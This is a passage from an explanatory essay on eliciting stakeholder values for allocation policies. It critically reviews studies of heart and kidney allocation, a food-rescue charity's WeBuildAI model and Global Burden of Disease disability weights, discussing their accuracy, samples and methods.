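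The 80% figure is the better guide, and it is respectable. People sometimes contradict their own earlier answers, as in the kidney studies, so no utility function could predict every choice. Zilberstein and colleagues report no repeated questions, so we can't tell how close 80% is to the highest accuracy possible for these respondents.

It is also unclear how accurate the weights are. The target was a distance of at most 0.05 from the true weights (scaled to length 1), but the algorithm guarantees this only for error-free answers. In simulations with random errors in utility of up to 0.1, the distance stayed below 0.35, which is seven times the target.

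Another 22 people, nearly half of those who started the questionnaire, gave up after 8.3 questions on average, and Zilberstein and colleagues excluded them from the analysis. If they left because weighing six numbers at a time was too hard or too dull, the method would work less well on a typical stakeholder than the results suggest.

Thirteen of the 26 respondents had written at least one explanation, and Zilberstein and colleagues used these to test whether language models could do better than a linear function. They gave three models each person's earlier answers and explanations, and asked the models to predict that person's ten test answers. The best model got 73.1% right. When the models also received the fitted weights, the best got 79.2%. The linear function got 82.3% for the same 13 people.

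The gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is four answers out of 130, so it doesn't show that the language models were worse. Two of the three models were also small, and a stronger one might do better. The result is some evidence that the explanations contained little that the weights had missed. It is weaker evidence that utility is linear, because the researchers didn't fit a curved additive function or one with cut-offs to the same answers.

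### From weights to a policy

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the respondents' weights and looked for a policy that would maximise the resulting utility function. They first calculated the best allocations for January to March 2019, assuming advance knowledge of which hearts and patients would arrive. They then trained a neural network to imitate those allocations without that knowledge, and tested it on a simulation of the rest of the year. For comparison, they tested a greedy rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years.

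| Metric | Mean weight (standard deviation) | Current policy | Greedy rule | Optimised policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years per heart | 0.37 (0.17) | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Waiting-list survival | 0.28 (0.20) | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 (0.09) | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 (0.08) | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
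| Rate, hard to match | 0.10 (0.16) | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 0.04 (0.04) | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of best achievable utility | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The weights can be interpreted only with the scales in the earlier table. The weight of 0.37 is for an improvement of 17 life years per heart, and the weight of 0.28 is for an improvement of 50 percentage points in survival on the waiting list. The average respondent therefore valued one extra life year per heart about as much as four percentage points of survival on the waiting list. Respondents differed considerably. The standard deviation of the weight on hard-to-match patients is larger than its mean, so a few people must have cared about these patients a great deal and most very little.

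The optimised policy achieved 0.95 of the best possible utility, against 0.66 for the current policy. But these ratios depend on where the utility scale has its zero, which comparisons can't determine. Every policy in the table gets about 0.21 of its utility from waiting-list survival because the survival scale starts at 50%. If it started at 87% and each percentage point kept its value, the current policy would score 0.39, the greedy rule 0.86 and the optimised policy 0.90. The share of the possible improvement over the current policy doesn't depend on the zero. The optimised policy achieved 84% of that improvement and the greedy rule 77%.

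The greedy rule therefore gets most of the benefit without anyone answering questions. About nine tenths of the optimised policy's advantage over the current one comes from life years, which more than doubled. The simulation's life-year estimates come from statistical models, and a policy that selects patients with large predicted gains will tend to pick those whose gains the models overestimate. The real improvement from both new policies could be much smaller.

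The respondents' weights could have added only the difference between the greedy rule and the optimised policy. The optimised policy yields 0.11 fewer life years per heart but raises the transplant rate by 5.4 points for disadvantaged communities and 3.3 points for patients who are hard to match. Only someone who gave these two groups almost no weight would prefer the greedy rule. The exact weights therefore matter little for this choice, and a policy optimised for equal weights might have done nearly as well, though Zilberstein and colleagues didn't test one.

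They also judged the optimised policy by the utility function they had built it to maximise. A high score shows that the optimisation works, but not that the respondents would like the result. An easy test would be to show the respondents the policies' simulated results without labels and ask which they prefer. Most would probably reject the current policy, which is better than the optimised one only on miles.

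The respondents were not a sample of the people the policy affects. Fourteen of the 26 had doctorates and 15 lived in the Northeast, and the study doesn't report whether any were transplant patients or doctors. With other respondents, the mean weights might be quite different, particularly for the two disadvantaged groups.

### Comparing outcomes or comparing decisions

Most earlier studies of organ allocation asked respondents which of two patients should get an organ, instead of asking about policies. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends. A respondent may think it right to give each heart to the sicker of two patients, but the sickest patients sometimes live only a short time after a transplant. If a policy followed her choices every time, she might be dismayed by how few life years it gained overall, a total that comparing two patients doesn't show her.

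The official process in the US is even further from comparing outcomes. It asks members of the public which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, matters more for ranking patients if all else is equal. Bouyssou and Pirlot call asking this kind of question a critical mistake.

In kidney exchange, a choice between patients can have consequences that nobody considered when making it. Patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets tie for the most. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's comparisons to break these ties.

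Researchers first asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk which attributes a kidney policy should and shouldn't take into account. The most popular were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. The researchers then described eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people each compared all 28 pairs of patients, which took about seven minutes per person and gave 8,092 answers.

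Freedman and colleagues fitted two Bradley-Terry models, one with a separate score for each patient and one with a weight for each of three attributes. The published table seems to list the second model's scores beside the wrong patients, since the scores as listed break the multiplication rule that such a model must obey. Rearranging them by patient number fixes this, and the two models then rank all eight patients in the same order. A linear function therefore fitted these pooled choices well.

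The paper reports no accuracy on held-out comparisons. As a rough substitute, the fitted scores imply that the higher-scoring patient should win about 85% of the time. But in 19 of the 28 pairs, one patient was at least as good on every attribute, so there was nothing to trade off. For the other nine pairs, the figure is about 73%. Some of the remaining 27% is disagreement between people, because the model gave everyone the same scores, as *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out.

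In simulations of five years of exchanges, about 62% of patients got a kidney with or without the new tie-breaking rule. But under the rule, young, healthy patients who rarely drank got one nearly twice as often as old patients who drank heavily and had had cancer. Almost all of this change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. The people who chose between patients knew nothing about blood types, so they could not have intended this or objected to it.

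The top patient's score was more than four times the next one's, but Freedman and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean saving that patient is four times as important. When they replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, the simulated matches were almost the same. They also didn't use the scores to choose between saving two patients and saving three, because nobody had compared groups of different sizes.

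### Donated food in Pittsburgh

The people in the kidney study had no connection with kidney exchanges. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with stakeholders of 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations that feed people. The charity's staff decided where each donation went, and they wanted to spread the food more fairly because 20% of the organisations were getting 70% of the donations.

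The 23 participants were staff, volunteers, donors and employees of the organisations that received food. Each compared 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients in a one-hour session. The pairs differed on eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and how long ago the organisation last received a donation. Thirteen of them later answered another 50 to 100 questions. Lee and colleagues fitted a separate linear Thurstone model for each person. They also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the linear models were more accurate.

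Participants who stayed in the study also wrote their own scoring rules, giving points for each factor. Fourteen people then answered 50 new comparisons, which tested both methods. The models learned from comparisons predicted 83% of the answers on average, and the hand-written rules predicted 78%. The learned model was more accurate for ten people and the written rule for three, with one tie. Individual results varied widely. One volunteer's learned model predicted only 56% of her answers, barely better than chance, while her own rule predicted 80%.

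This is one of the few direct tests of comparisons against stated weights with real stakeholders, and it favours comparisons only modestly. Many participants had retrained their learned models after writing their rules, so the models reflected more recent thinking than the rules did. When 15 people saw both models and how they worked, without being told which was which, ten chose the learned one. Another participant chose his written rule although it was right only 76% of the time, against 90% for the learned model. He thought a policy should follow from principles, and didn't trust his own case-by-case answers.

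The two methods also led participants to consider different things. One staff member thought about day-to-day operations when she compared two recipients, and her learned model gave travel time a lot of weight. When she wrote a rule, she thought about ideals and gave more points for low income and poverty. She eventually chose the learned model as closer to what mattered in practice. Other participants found the comparisons emotional because they thought of real organisations, and one described writing rules as "robotic". These differences support Zilberstein and colleagues' concern that people may give different answers about a single decision and about the policy as a whole.

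Each person's model ranked all the organisations, and a Borda count combined the rankings to recommend a recipient. Participants thought staff should have the most influence, and on average gave them 46% of the votes. When Lee and colleagues ran the combined model on 1,760 past donations, it sent food to poorer areas than staff had (a median poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%), distributed it more evenly, and slightly shortened the median trip, from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

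These are better grounds for confidence than a score on the fitted utility function, because the charity had said beforehand that it wanted a fairer distribution without longer trips. But Lee and colleagues explain that the people who eat the food took no part, because they generally knew nothing about the delivery process and the charity had no contact details for them. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

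Comparing decisions worked reasonably well here, and it needs no simulator, whereas comparing outcomes is of little use unless someone can predict what each policy will do. It can also capture views about decisions that totals don't reflect. In the kidney survey, 80 responses said the policy should consider age and 10 said it shouldn't. A heart policy that maximises life years may well favour younger patients, and the six metrics wouldn't reveal this to someone who thinks it wrong.

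When the choice is between whole policies, such as the clinic's four appointment systems, comparing outcomes is still the better default because the stakeholder sees what she will get. If she also objects to certain ways of achieving those outcomes, the analyst can rule them out before optimising.

### Disability weights

Some surveys have used comparisons on a far larger scale. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health the world loses to each disease and injury. To combine deaths and illnesses in one total, it uses a disability weight for each state of health, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. A year lived in a state with a weight of 0.25 counts as a quarter of a year lost.

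Since the 2010 edition, these weights have come from paired comparisons by the general public. *The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015* explains that respondents say which of two hypothetical people in different states of health is healthier. The later rounds cover 235 health states and draw on surveys in nine countries, including Bangladesh, Tanzania, Sweden and the United States, and on an open internet survey.

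National surveys have since repeated the exercise. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* covers 255 health states in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports a 2019 survey in which 37,318 people answered 15 comparisons each, giving about 560,000 answers, or roughly 21 for each possible pair of the 231 health states. Fifteen answers are far too few to fit a separate scale for each person, so the researchers pooled everyone's answers and fitted Thurstone's model by probit regression.

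The pooled comparisons rank the states and estimate the gaps between them, but don't show where full health and death belong on the scale. The surveys therefore include a few population health equivalence questions, three per person in Japan. Respondents typically judge whether a health programme that prevents a number of deaths does more good than one that spares a larger number of people a lasting illness. If preventing 1,000 deaths seems as good as preventing 4,000 cases of an illness, the weight for that illness is 1,000/4,000, or 0.25.

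Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, tried to avoid these questions by including "full health" and "being dead" among the states that people compared. This is simpler, but nearly everyone says a person in full health is healthier than one with a serious illness, so the ends of the scale depend heavily on the assumed shape of the noise.

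People in different countries broadly agree on how severe health conditions are, but agree less on individual weights. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) reported "highly consistent results" across cultures. The Japanese weights also correlated strongly with the global ones from the 2013 edition, but 55 of the 226 weights common to both surveys differed by more than a factor of two. Some of these may be for mild conditions, where a difference of 0.005 is enough to double the weight, but two sets of weights can also correlate strongly when their sizes differ greatly.

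*Disability Weights Estimates From India in 2018* found almost no agreement between its ranking of health conditions and the global ranking (rank correlation 0.10), although the rankings from two Indian states were very similar to each other (0.82). The study covered only about a dozen conditions, so a few differences could lower the correlation a lot.

Agreement should also be easier here than in the heart study, because respondents judge which person is healthier, not what they would give up to make that person well. Two people could agree on every disability weight and still disagree about whether a hospital should spend its money on the few patients with the worst conditions or the many with milder ones.
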